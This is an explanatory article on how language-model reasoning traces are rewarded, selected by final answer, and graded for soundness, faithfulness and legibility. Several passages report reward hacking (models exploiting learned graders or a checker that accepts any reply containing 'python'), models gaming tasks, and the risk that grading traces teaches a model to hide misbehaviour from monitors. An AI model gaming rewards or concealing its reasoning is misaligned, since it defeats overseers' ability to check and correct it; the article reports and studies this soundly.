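# Correct answers and sound reasoning in language models: how reasoning traces are selected, graded and made readable

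## Reasoning traces, final answers and three ways a trace can be good

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it works out how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training. Many current models write at some length before giving a final answer, and this text is called a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought.

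Traces help models answer hard questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two replies to a riddle whose answer is coffee beans. A model that answers immediately suggests a sugar cube, while one that writes a trace before answering considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then chooses the beans. But its trace is confused in places. For example, the model writes that the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well", then gives a reason to think they don't.

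A smaller problem shows how a trace with errors can still reach the correct answer. A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens and gives 6 pens away. How many remain? A model might write "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 6 = 30" and give 30 as the final answer. Another attempt might read "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 6 = 30". Both steps in the second attempt are wrong, since 3 × 12 is 36 and 38 − 6 is 32, but the errors cancel and the final answer is again 30.

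Training affects which of these traces a model is likely to write. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers often refine it by reinforcement learning. The model produces replies, and a program or a person gives each one a score, called the reward. The training procedure then changes the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described a model that makes 15 guesses at a problem. Only correct guesses earn a reward, so the model has nothing to learn from if all 15 are wrong.

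Suppose one of 15 attempts at the pens problem is the trace containing "3 × 12 = 38". Its final answer, 30, is correct, so it earns the same reward as a flawless attempt, and training makes the whole trace more likely, including the error. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is an *outcome reward*. A *process reward* depends on the quality of the intermediate steps, so it would penalize the trace for the error regardless of what followed.

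### Right answers, wrong answers and the steps before them

A trace is *sound* if every step is correct and follows from the question and the earlier steps. A right or wrong answer can come with a sound or unsound trace, which makes four combinations. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) counted how often each combination occurs in difficult physics. They gave 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard exam questions, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for numbered steps. For each of the 237 traces, they recorded whether the answer was right and which step, if any, was the first false one.

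| Final answer | Steps | The pens problem | Physics traces in Yeadon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 6 = 30. Answer: 30 | 130 |
| Right | Unsound | 3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 6 = 30. Answer: 30 | 24 |
| Wrong | Unsound | 3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 6 = 32. Answer: 32 | 83 |
| Wrong | Sound | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 6 = 30. Answer: 36 | 0 |

Of the 154 right answers, 24 (about 16%) came with at least one false step. This figure is uncertain because physicists and language models labelled the traces separately and often disagreed, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases himself. The test was also a little more lenient than a strict test of soundness, because it did not count a plausible claim without a proof as false.

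The zero in the last row is almost a logical necessity, because if every step is right and the answer is just the last step, the answer is right too. An answer that follows a sound trace can be marked wrong only if the model makes an error between the trace and the answer (such as copying 30 as 36) or if the answer key is wrong. Faulty keys are not rare. Of 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense, and they corrected the key for 14 of the 79 questions they kept. Some sound traces could have been counted as failures under the original key.

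*TRACE* (2026), which introduces a method for scoring the quality of a trace's argument, adds the looser case of a well-built argument about a misread question. A model that reads "gives 6 pens away" as "buys 6 more" will write "36 + 6 = 42". The arithmetic is correct, but the step is unsound under the strict definition because it does not follow from the question.

A *flawed-but-correct trace* reaches the right answer despite a false step, so an outcome reward scores it the same as a sound trace. These false steps vary in kind. Among the 24 physics cases, eight errors were in an approach that the model later dropped or repaired, seven were side remarks, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that did not affect the requested result. In the pens problem, a trace with a harmless error would be "3 × 12 = 36, which is a prime number, and 36 − 6 = 30".

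The argument for the answer itself failed in only two of the 24 traces. One question asked, in part, whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model argued that an amplitude, a different quantity, falls. It answered "down", which happens to be correct for the frequency too. The other question asked how many values of a certain kind lie below 14. The model treated two distinct values, about 11.79 and 11.85, as one value occurring twice, but both lie below 14, so the count was still correct. The trace with 38 in it is a lucky case of the same kind. On this evidence, such cases are the exception among flawed traces that reach correct answers.

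### Sound, faithful, legible

Soundness concerns only the steps as written, so a sound trace can still lack two other qualities. A trace is *faithful* if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer, and *legible* if a reader can follow it well enough to notice its errors.

The text of the trace "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 6 = 30" is not enough to show whether it is faithful. The model may have computed 38 and then made a second mistake in the subtraction, in which case the trace accurately records a bad calculation. Or it may have computed 36 internally and written 38 by mistake. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes this second possibility as silent error correction. Its sign is that a person who followed the written steps exactly would not reach the model's answer, since 38 − 6 is 32, not 30.

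In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such cases by planting small errors, such as "3 + 4 = 6", in the traces of openly available models and letting the models continue. In one case, the error led the trace to conclude $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18. On school-level word problems, the DeepSeek-R1 models they tested gave a correct final answer after a wrong conclusion in the trace in 55% to 78% of cases. Without planted errors, the highest rate was 1.9%. We can infer little from that figure about traces like the one with the pens, because the researchers judged each trace by its conclusion and not line by line, so a trace that concluded "30" would have passed.

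Each of the three properties can occur without the other two. For example, a model might copy its answer from a "30" written in the margin of the question, then write for an English reader, "Kolme kertaa kaksitoista on kolmekymmentäkuusi, miinus kuusi on kolmekymmentä." This is the correct calculation in Finnish. The reasoning is sound, but it played no part in producing the answer, and a reader who doesn't know Finnish could not understand it.

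If the model actually miscalculates 3 × 12 as 38 and 38 − 6 as 30, and records this work as "zk38 vv30", the trace is faithful but not good in either of the other two ways. It reports the two wrong results the model relied on, but in a shorthand nobody can check. A trace is merely legible if the model instead takes its answer from the pencilled 30 and writes "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 6 = 30". Anyone who can do the arithmetic will spot both mistakes, but neither affected the answer.

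Researchers make these distinctions too, sometimes in different terms. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) separates faithful traces from "valid" ones, whose steps are correct and consistent with each other, and points out that a trace may report exactly what a model relied on and still be wrong. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) treats legibility as separate from both. On its scale, a confused or mistaken trace can get full marks as long as a person can follow it, so the trace with 38 would score very well. A trace in a different language from the question, like the Finnish one, gets the lowest mark.

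An easy-to-read trace can also mislead readers about which sentences affect the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) compares two sentences from one trace on a geometry problem. Both begin with "Alternatively" and raise the possibility of an earlier mistake. The researchers had the model continue many times from just before and just after each sentence. Although nothing in the wording indicates a difference, one sentence did not change how often the model reached its eventual answer, while the other raised the rate from about 52% to about 94%.

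*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that some researchers use "faithful" for text that agrees with the question and the earlier steps, and others for text that represents the model's internal process. Only the second sense keeps "faithful" distinct from "sound". *GRACE* (2026), a test of reasoning over supplied documents, uses "faithful" for steps that stay true to the documents, and reports that 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still reach the right answer. In the terms used for the pens problem, this finding is about soundness. The 49.5% is a share of flawed traces, so it isn't directly comparable to the 16% in physics. The comparable physics figure is 24 of 107, or 22%.

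The same difficulty affects the largest set of human labels, *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for which two experts read more than a thousand traces from four models. They judged 185 of the 790 traces with right answers to be unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers to be faithful. So whether an answer is right is poor evidence of whether its trace is faithful. But because nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, the experts had to rely on visible signs such as skipped steps. More than half of their "unfaithful" labels went to breaks in the logic of the text, which are closer to unsoundness.

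### Who needs more than the answer

A wrong intermediate step can do damage even when the final answer is correct, if a person or a program reuses that step. A shopkeeper who wants to know how many pens remain needs only the final answer, 30, and can check it by counting the pens. But if the shopkeeper also copies the incorrect "38" from the trace into the delivery record, the record will be wrong. Nwadike and colleagues make the same point about debugging, teaching and AI systems that operate other software.

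Teachers know that a pupil can get the right answer by flawed reasoning. A pupil who has to work out (−8) − (−5) may reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the numbers are negative, so the answer is −3. That answer is correct, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, studied 20,964 answers from a mathematics platform, each with the pupil's explanation. Of these, 343 (under 2%) were right by flawed reasoning, and 138 of the 343 came from this one subtraction, because the false rule happens to give the right answer for its numbers. The pupil needs the rule corrected, and marking the answer right does not do that. For the same reason, a pupil who learns from a model's trace needs its steps to be sound.

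Doctors face a version of this in which every explanation reads well. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares two models' replies to one medical exam question. Both are fluent, confident and similar in length, but they differ on a single anatomical fact that decides the answer. A doctor can look up that fact to choose between the replies, but only if the doctor sees the explanations as well as the chosen options.

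People who check AI systems want to know whether a model is planning something harmful, so for them the trace matters more than the answer. Emmons and colleagues argue that a reader can catch a harmful plan only if the reasoning behind it appears in the trace in a form the reader understands. Traces that reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning are useful practice for these readers. As Yeadon and colleagues note, a model that games its task can also get an acceptable result by unacceptable means, and checking only the result misses both problems.

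Mathematicians want the argument, because a bare "true" or "false" doesn't settle an open conjecture. Models now supply such arguments. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Researchers still disagree about what the trace behind such a result represents. John Pavlus asked several of them for his July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, and got incompatible answers. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told him that the model reasons as a human would and that anyone can look at its chain of thought, although OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary. Kambhampati compared traces to the mumbling people do to jog their memory, where the words themselves hardly matter.

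Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Pavlus that how much a model's reasoning matters depends on what the model is used for. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structure, writes no trace, and biologists who can test its predictions do well without one. From a model that does research, she would still want "the right answer for the right reason", whether or not someone can check the result.

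## How traces are selected by final answer, and why developers do it

Developers can select traces by final answer during training, so that the model learns from traces that end in a correct answer. They can also do it after training, when the model has written several replies to one question and they need to pick an answer. In both cases a program compares the final answers and ignores the steps.

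### Keeping the traces that end correctly

The simplest method is to throw away every trace that ends in a wrong answer and train the model on the rest. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, did this with GPT-J, a small, openly available language model. Their Self-Taught Reasoner needs many questions with known answers, but only about ten worked examples that include reasoning. It runs in a loop:

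1. The model sees the worked examples and writes a trace and an answer for each question.
2. A program keeps the traces whose answer matches the known one.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it receives the right answer as a hint and writes a new trace. If this trace ends in the right answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint.
4. The researchers train the original model on all the traces they kept, then repeat the loop with the improved model.

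Without the third step, the model would learn nothing from questions it cannot yet solve, and the loop would stall. But a trace written from a hint is an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer, because the model had the answer before it wrote the trace.

The loop worked well for its time. GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life. Trained on the answers alone, the same model reached 60.0% and a model 30 times larger reached 73.0%. On school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 5.8% to 10.7%.

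Zelikman and colleagues did not check the steps in the traces. They assumed that traces with right answers are better on the whole than traces with wrong ones, and they reported where this assumption fails. A guess on a five-choice question is right about 20% of the time, however bad the reasoning. Some of the traces with right answers were circular: the answer must have the property in the question, this option has it, so this option is the answer. When the researchers made the model's choice of words more random to collect more right answers, more of the right answers came with wrong reasoning. On addition problems, the traces turned into nonsense and the model stopped improving. How to filter out bad reasoning remained an open problem.

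Developers still use this filter as one stage of a longer process. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes how the company sampled several traces for each of thousands of questions and kept those with correct answers and readable formatting.

### Rewarding right answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also uses the failures that filtering discards, by making the model less likely to write what led to wrong answers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a typical question, the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The model writes its answer in a box, and a program extracts it and compares it with the correct answer, 77. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The check works, in Lambert's words, "regardless of how the model arrived at" the answer. For coding tasks, the program runs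 the model's code on test cases instead.

DeepSeek trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, almost entirely in this way. In each training step, the model wrote 16 replies to each of 32 questions. A reply could earn one reward for a right answer and another for placing its reasoning between two markers. After 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

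The procedure that turns these rewards into changes in the weights is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each reply with the other replies to the same question. If reply *i* has reward *rᵢ*, its *advantage* is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the text of the reply more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the push. Suppose a model writes eight replies to the pens problem, and three of them end in 30:

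| Reply | Trace | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 6 = 30 | 30 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 2 | 12 + 12 + 12 = 36, 36 − 6 = 30 | 30 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 3 | 3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 6 = 30 | 30 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 4 | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 6 = 32 | 32 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 5 | 3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 6 = 32 | 32 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 6 | 3 × 12 = 36, 36 + 6 = 42 | 42 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 3 + 12 = 15, 15 − 6 = 9 | 9 | 0 | −0.77 |
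| 8 | 12 − 6 = 6, 3 × 6 = 18 | 18 | 0 | −0.77 |

The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. So each right reply has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 ≈ 1.29, and each wrong reply has (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 ≈ −0.77. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a right reply gets a larger advantage when fewer of the replies are right.

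If all eight replies are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. This is why Kambhampati's model learns nothing from 15 wrong guesses. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes leaving such groups out of the training batches.

With an outcome reward, GRPO assigns the whole reply's advantage to each of its tokens (words or pieces of words). The false "38" in reply 3 therefore gets +1.29, the same as the true "36" in reply 1. The first step of reply 4 is also true, but it gets −0.77 because of the mistake that follows it.

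Replies 1, 4 and 6 have 36 after "3 × 12 =", and their advantages sum to about −0.3. Replies 3 and 5 have 38 there, and their advantages sum to about +0.5. Training on this group alone would push the model towards writing 38.

That result is bad luck in a small sample. Over many groups, a step becomes more likely if replies that contain it reach the correct answer more often than the model's other replies to the same question. This will usually reinforce true steps and not false ones, but only experiments can show how much it improves the soundness of whole traces.

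An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), normally trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from each point in the reply. Tokens that raise the predicted reward can then get more credit than others. DeepSeek avoided the second model to save memory and computation. The company also argued that predicting the reward is especially hard for long traces, because the model may later revise what it wrote.

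### Voting when the model answers

A developer can also select by final answer without changing the model at all. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a program returns the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this majority vote. For *m* replies with answers *a₁* to *aₘ*, it chooses

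the answer *a* that maximises Σᵢ 1(*aᵢ* = *a*)

where 1(*aᵢ* = *a*) is 1 if reply *i* gave the answer *a*, and 0 otherwise. The method needs no answer key. In the table of eight replies, 30 gets three votes, 32 gets two, and 42, 9 and 18 get one each. So 30 wins, even though most of the replies are wrong.

The vote works here because the wrong answers differ from each other. If the model had misread "gives away" as "buys" in all five wrong replies, 42 would have won by five votes to three. Wang and colleagues expected correct reasoning to lead to the same answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, and their results fit this. With 40 replies per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on school-level word problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the reply gave no further gain.

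Voting also helps newer models. DeepSeek reports that it raised DeepSeek-R1's score on the 2024 AIME from 79.8% to 86.7%. But voting helps little when a model rarely finds the right answer. On the same competition, voting among 64 answers raised the score of OpenAI's older GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

The vote counts only each trace's final answer, so the trace with "3 × 12 = 38" counts as much as a sound one. If the developer wants to show a trace along with the winning answer of 30, the vote gives no reason to choose either of the sound traces over the flawed one.

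### Why developers check the answer

The most practical reason is cost. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, notes that a program gives the same score every time, instantly and almost for free, with no second model to run. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of answer checkers, says the central appeal of RLVR is that it needs no human labelling. This matters at the scale of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, which involved about 5.3 million replies at 512 per step, many of them thousands of tokens long.

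Marking the steps of even a small fraction of these traces would take a lot of skilled work, and the marks would contain errors. The labellers in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, for example, often disagreed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known set of human labels for the steps of mathematical solutions.

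If a developer trains a model to grade answers (a reward model), the model being trained on those grades may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, raising its score without improving its work. This is called *reward hacking*. DeepSeek was already grading by rules wherever possible for this reason, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For DeepSeek-R1, the company used no learned reward models on reasoning tasks, because it had seen reward hacking when using them in large training runs. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case from another group, which used a language model as the grader. The grader tended to approve replies that merely opened as if reasoning were about to follow, and after a model was trained against it, 94% of that model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

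Developers also want models to do well on what users and benchmarks measure. Lambert writes that RLVR often suits developers better than older methods because it focuses on "performance rather than behavior". They can supply questions with correct answers and let the model find a way to reach those answers. DeepSeek made a similar choice for general requests, where it did use a learned reward model. It scored helpfulness on the final summary and ignored the trace, partly to avoid interfering with the reasoning. These are developers' own views of what matters to users, so they are weaker evidence than the figures on cost and reward hacking.

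The last reason is more speculative. DeepSeek suspected that human examples limit a model to human ways of solving problems, and that a model rewarded only for answers might find better ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to check its work and try other approaches without being given examples of either at this stage of training. However, the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's success shows that developers can do without a special set of human traces, but not that the model found methods no person would write.

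### DeepSeek's case against step reward models

DeepSeek also tried a step reward model, a model trained to score each step of a trace, and gave three reasons for abandoning it. One was that it is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning. A trace that compares two readings of a poem, for example, doesn't divide into clear steps the way the pens problem divides into a multiplication and a subtraction.

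It is also hard to tell whether a given step is correct. DeepSeek found that models may not label steps well enough, and that people label them too slowly to produce the quantity needed. The third reason is reward hacking, which the company considered inevitable once a model scores the steps. Retraining the scorer to keep up would use more computing power and complicate the process.

These arguments apply mainly to large-scale training. DeepSeek accepted that a step reward model is good at ranking a few finished replies and at guiding a search for a solution, but judged that its benefits in training did not justify the extra computation. It presented this as its own experience, not as proof that the approach cannot work. The discussion contains no measurements, so it is better evidence of why DeepSeek made its decision than of whether developers in general should reward steps.

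### When the checker is wrong

Answer checkers also make mistakes. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular programs for checking mathematical answers. More than 99% of the answers these programs accepted were right, but on average they rejected 14% of right answers, usually because of the format. For example, a program may treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different answers. The programs rejected 22% of right answers on a harder set of problems, and more than 40% on general science questions. *TinyV* (2025) traces most such errors to ordinary words in the model's answer or the answer key.

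If reply 2 in the table had ended in "thirty" and the program had rejected it, only replies 1 and 3 would have earned a reward, each with an advantage of 1.73. Reply 2 would have received −0.58, so training would have discouraged it even though its reasoning is sound. Training would also have encouraged the trace with 38 in it more strongly than before.

Huang and colleagues tried to fix this by having a small language model recheck rejected answers. This raised the trained model's average on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then trained the small model to judge answers more accurately. It did better on a fixed set of answers, but during reinforcement learning the model being trained learned to produce patterns that the small model wrongly accepted, and the best average was only 55.6%. A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will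 work during training.

Tests for computer code tend to err the other way and accept wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which an automated attacker looked for faulty repairs that would still pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled.

How much damage such errors do depends mostly on whether the model can learn to cause them. Suppose a checker accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones, purely at random. The useful part of the training signal then shrinks by the factor

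*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A checker that rejects 14% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones has *J* = 0.86, so learning is only a little slower. A model can still learn when *J* is as low as 0.2. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, researchers reduced *J* to 0.2 by flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Other models tolerated less noise, and one collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped.

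Checker errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. In another experiment from the review, the checker accepted any reply containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. *Where the Verifier Fails* and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of faulty code tests, both argue that real checkers make this persistent kind of error. The good results with random errors may therefore be too reassuring.

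Gupta and Joshi add that what counts as an error depends on what the developer wants. If the developer wants valid reasoning, a right answer from flawed steps is a false positive, even when the checker grades the answer correctly. By that standard, ρ⁺ in the physics study was 22%, the share of unsound traces that ended in a right answer. Random errors of this kind would only slow the model's progress towards sound reasoning. But if the flawed traces with right answers share habits that the model can pick up, such as guessing from the listed options, training could strengthen those habits.

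### Tasks with no short answer

Many tasks have no final answer that a program can check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. The company also had no reliable reward for writing, so it relied on examples prepared with human help and a short period of reinforcement learning with learned reward models. Only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training used rewards based on human preferences, because more such steps risked reward hacking.

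By 2026, developers were also using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good reply. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), a language model judges each criterion separately, and the main criteria have weights of 1.0, 0.6 or 0.3. If a rubric had one criterion of each weight, a reply that met only the 1.0 and 0.3 criteria would score 1.3 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.68, before any deductions for specific mistakes. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports substantial gains from modest numbers of rubrics written by experts. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to essays and reports, but they again require the expert labour and fallible judge that developers had hoped to avoid.

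For questions that do have a short answer, the simple reward remained popular. Researchers at the Chinese developer Skywork AI (He et al., 2025) wrote that DeepSeek-R1 had shown that a simple rule-based reward was enough for large gains in reasoning. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, recalled the early results that convinced him the company could scale up this kind of model, and described the training as letting models "form their own chains of thought".

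OpenAI also has a safety reason to leave the trace out of the reward. Its policy is not to grade traces directly when training reasoning models, because a model rewarded for well-behaved traces might learn to hide its misbehaviour. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI accidentally broke this policy in some training runs for recent models by letting the language models that graded replies see the traces. OpenAI found these cases only after building a system to search past training runs for them. Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models.

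## Grading the steps of a trace for soundness

Selecting traces by their final answers does not show how many of the selected traces are sound. The steps must be read to find out, and the count depends on what the reader treats as an error and how well the reader can spot one.

### Four criteria for a good step

Researchers judge traces by many overlapping standards, and often give different standards the same name. Lee and Hockenmaier sort them into four criteria. Each has an example of failure in the pens problem, with its 3 boxes of 12 pens:

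| Criterion | What it requires of a step | A step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | It agrees with the question and any documents supplied with it | "The shop has 4 boxes of 12 pens" |
| Validity | It contains no error and follows from earlier steps | "3 × 12 = 38" |
| Coherence | It uses only what earlier steps have introduced | "36 − 6 = 30" as the opening step, with no mention of where 36 came from |
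| Utility | It helps to reach the right answer | "36 is a square number" |

A step can fail several criteria at once, and the same sentence can fail different criteria in different contexts. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example "Albert Einstein died in 1965". If the question gives the year as 1955, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid, because those facts lead to 1955.

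Soundness combines groundedness and validity. A sound trace can still skip steps or include pointless ones, and readers disagree about which steps it can skip. Two research teams labelled explanations from the same science collection, and only one team considered "A part of something is present in that something" a necessary step. None of the four criteria covers faithfulness, which has to be tested with experiments on the model itself.

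Utility is easy to measure but can be a poor guide to soundness. One way to measure it is to check whether a step lies on a known solution. In the Game of 24, where a player has to make 24 from four numbers, "5 + 7 = 12" is useful if the other numbers are 6 and 4, because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. Another way is to estimate how likely the model is to reach the right answer after writing the step, which requires only an answer key. But if a model that writes "3 × 12 = 38" still usually reaches the correct answer, 30, this false step will get a high score. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in *Hard2Verify* to step reward models trained on such estimates.

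Graders may also struggle to distinguish the criteria. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as a *judge*, a language model that grades another model's trace. The judge scored internal consistency, coherence, utility and factual accuracy. Across 54 model-benchmark pairs, the first three scores had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another. Factual accuracy was less correlated with them, at 0.35 to 0.61. Four scores from one judge may therefore provide little more information than two.

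### What counts as a step, and as an error

A grader has to divide the trace into steps before marking it. The simplest way is to treat each sentence or paragraph as a step. Researchers can also have a language model divide the text, or tell the model that writes the trace to number its steps.

How a trace is split into steps affects the share of steps that are wrong. Suppose a trace has 12 sentences in three paragraphs, and one sentence is false. The share is 1 in 12 if each sentence is a step, and 1 in 3 if each paragraph is. Either way, the trace contains an error, so studies are easier to compare by their *trace error rate*, the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contains at least one wrong step.

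A grader can mark every step or stop at the first error. ProcessBench, a widely used test of graders, requires graders to find only the first error, which saves work and avoids having to decide how to mark steps that build on a mistake. In "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 6 = 32", for example, the subtraction is correct in itself, and many schoolteachers would give credit for it. In Hard2Verify, where people labelled every step, the subtraction counts as wrong because it uses the incorrect 38. Under this rule, an error in the second of ten steps can lead to nine steps being marked wrong.

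Missing steps are harder to mark. If a proof covers positive numbers but omits negative ones, every sentence in it may be true. In such cases, Pandit and colleagues told their annotators to mark the error at the step that draws the conclusion.

Models also correct themselves, as in "3 × 12 = 38. Wait, that's 36. 36 − 6 = 30." This trace is unsound by the strict definition because it contains a false step. In the physics results of Yeadon and colleagues, leaving out the eight traces in which the model later dropped or repaired the faulty approach would reduce the trace error rate from about 16% to about 10%.

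A judge may be harsh on traces in which the model corrects its own errors. Pathak and colleagues describe a small model that had to add 11 to the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132. It first found a factor of 4 and an answer of 15, then got a factor of 12 with a second method, wrote that it was confused, checked again and correctly answered 23. GPT-4o-mini gave the trace 2 out of 5 on all four qualities. Some of that penalty was for repetition, but the score doesn't distinguish errors the model fixed from errors it kept. A corrected error does little harm to a person who reads to the end, but a program that copies the first result it finds would copy the wrong number. It would help if studies reported separate counts of corrected and uncorrected errors.

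### How people grade, and how far they agree

Careful grading takes a long time. Hard2Verify employed 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They read model-written solutions to competition problems alongside the official solutions, and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models as aids. After one person labelled a solution, it went through three rounds of review to settle disagreements. The first labelling took 90 minutes per solution on average, or nearly ten minutes per step, and a review took 63 minutes. The whole project took more than 500 hours.

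Pandit and colleagues do not report how often the annotators disagreed before the reviews. This is some reason for concern, because the physics study had disputed labels and PRM800K contains errors.

Pathak and colleagues tested their judge against ten people, who each scored 50 traces from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities. The judge's score was within one point of the person's in 78% of cases, and the rank correlation was 0.73. Agreement within one point is a loose standard, because two graders picking scores at random would reach it 52% of the time. Only one person read each trace, so the test didn't measure how far people agree with each other, and it is hard to know how much of the gap between judge and person comes from the judge's errors.

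### Hard2Verify's results

The problems in Hard2Verify come from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Pandit and colleagues, who work mainly at the software company Salesforce, chose 80 problems and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each write one solution per problem, without web search or code. They removed unsuitable solutions, such as those with a few very long steps, and kept 200, which contain 1,860 steps. Of these solutions, 78.5% are for open-ended problems, which have no short answer for a program to check.

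The annotators judged 1,080 steps correct (58%) and 780 wrong. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest shares of correct steps, but GPT-5 wrote clearly more solutions that were correct throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. The published scores imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout, so the other two models produced 38 of them in 128 attempts. Errors usually began after a few correct steps.

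These figures describe finished solutions. The models were told to return only an exam-style proof, so most of their false starts would have been in the reasoning before it. The figures also don't give a trace error rate, because most of the problems have no final answer to get right.

The main purpose of Hard2Verify was to test automatic graders. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 of them, 23 general language models and six step reward models, on whether they accepted correct steps and caught wrong ones. If a grader accepts a share *a* of correct steps and catches a share *c* of wrong steps, its *balanced F1* is

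2*ac* ÷ (*a* + *c*)

A grader that accepts everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. Seven of the results show the range:

| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1 for finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6 | 60.6 |
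| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4 | 2.5 |

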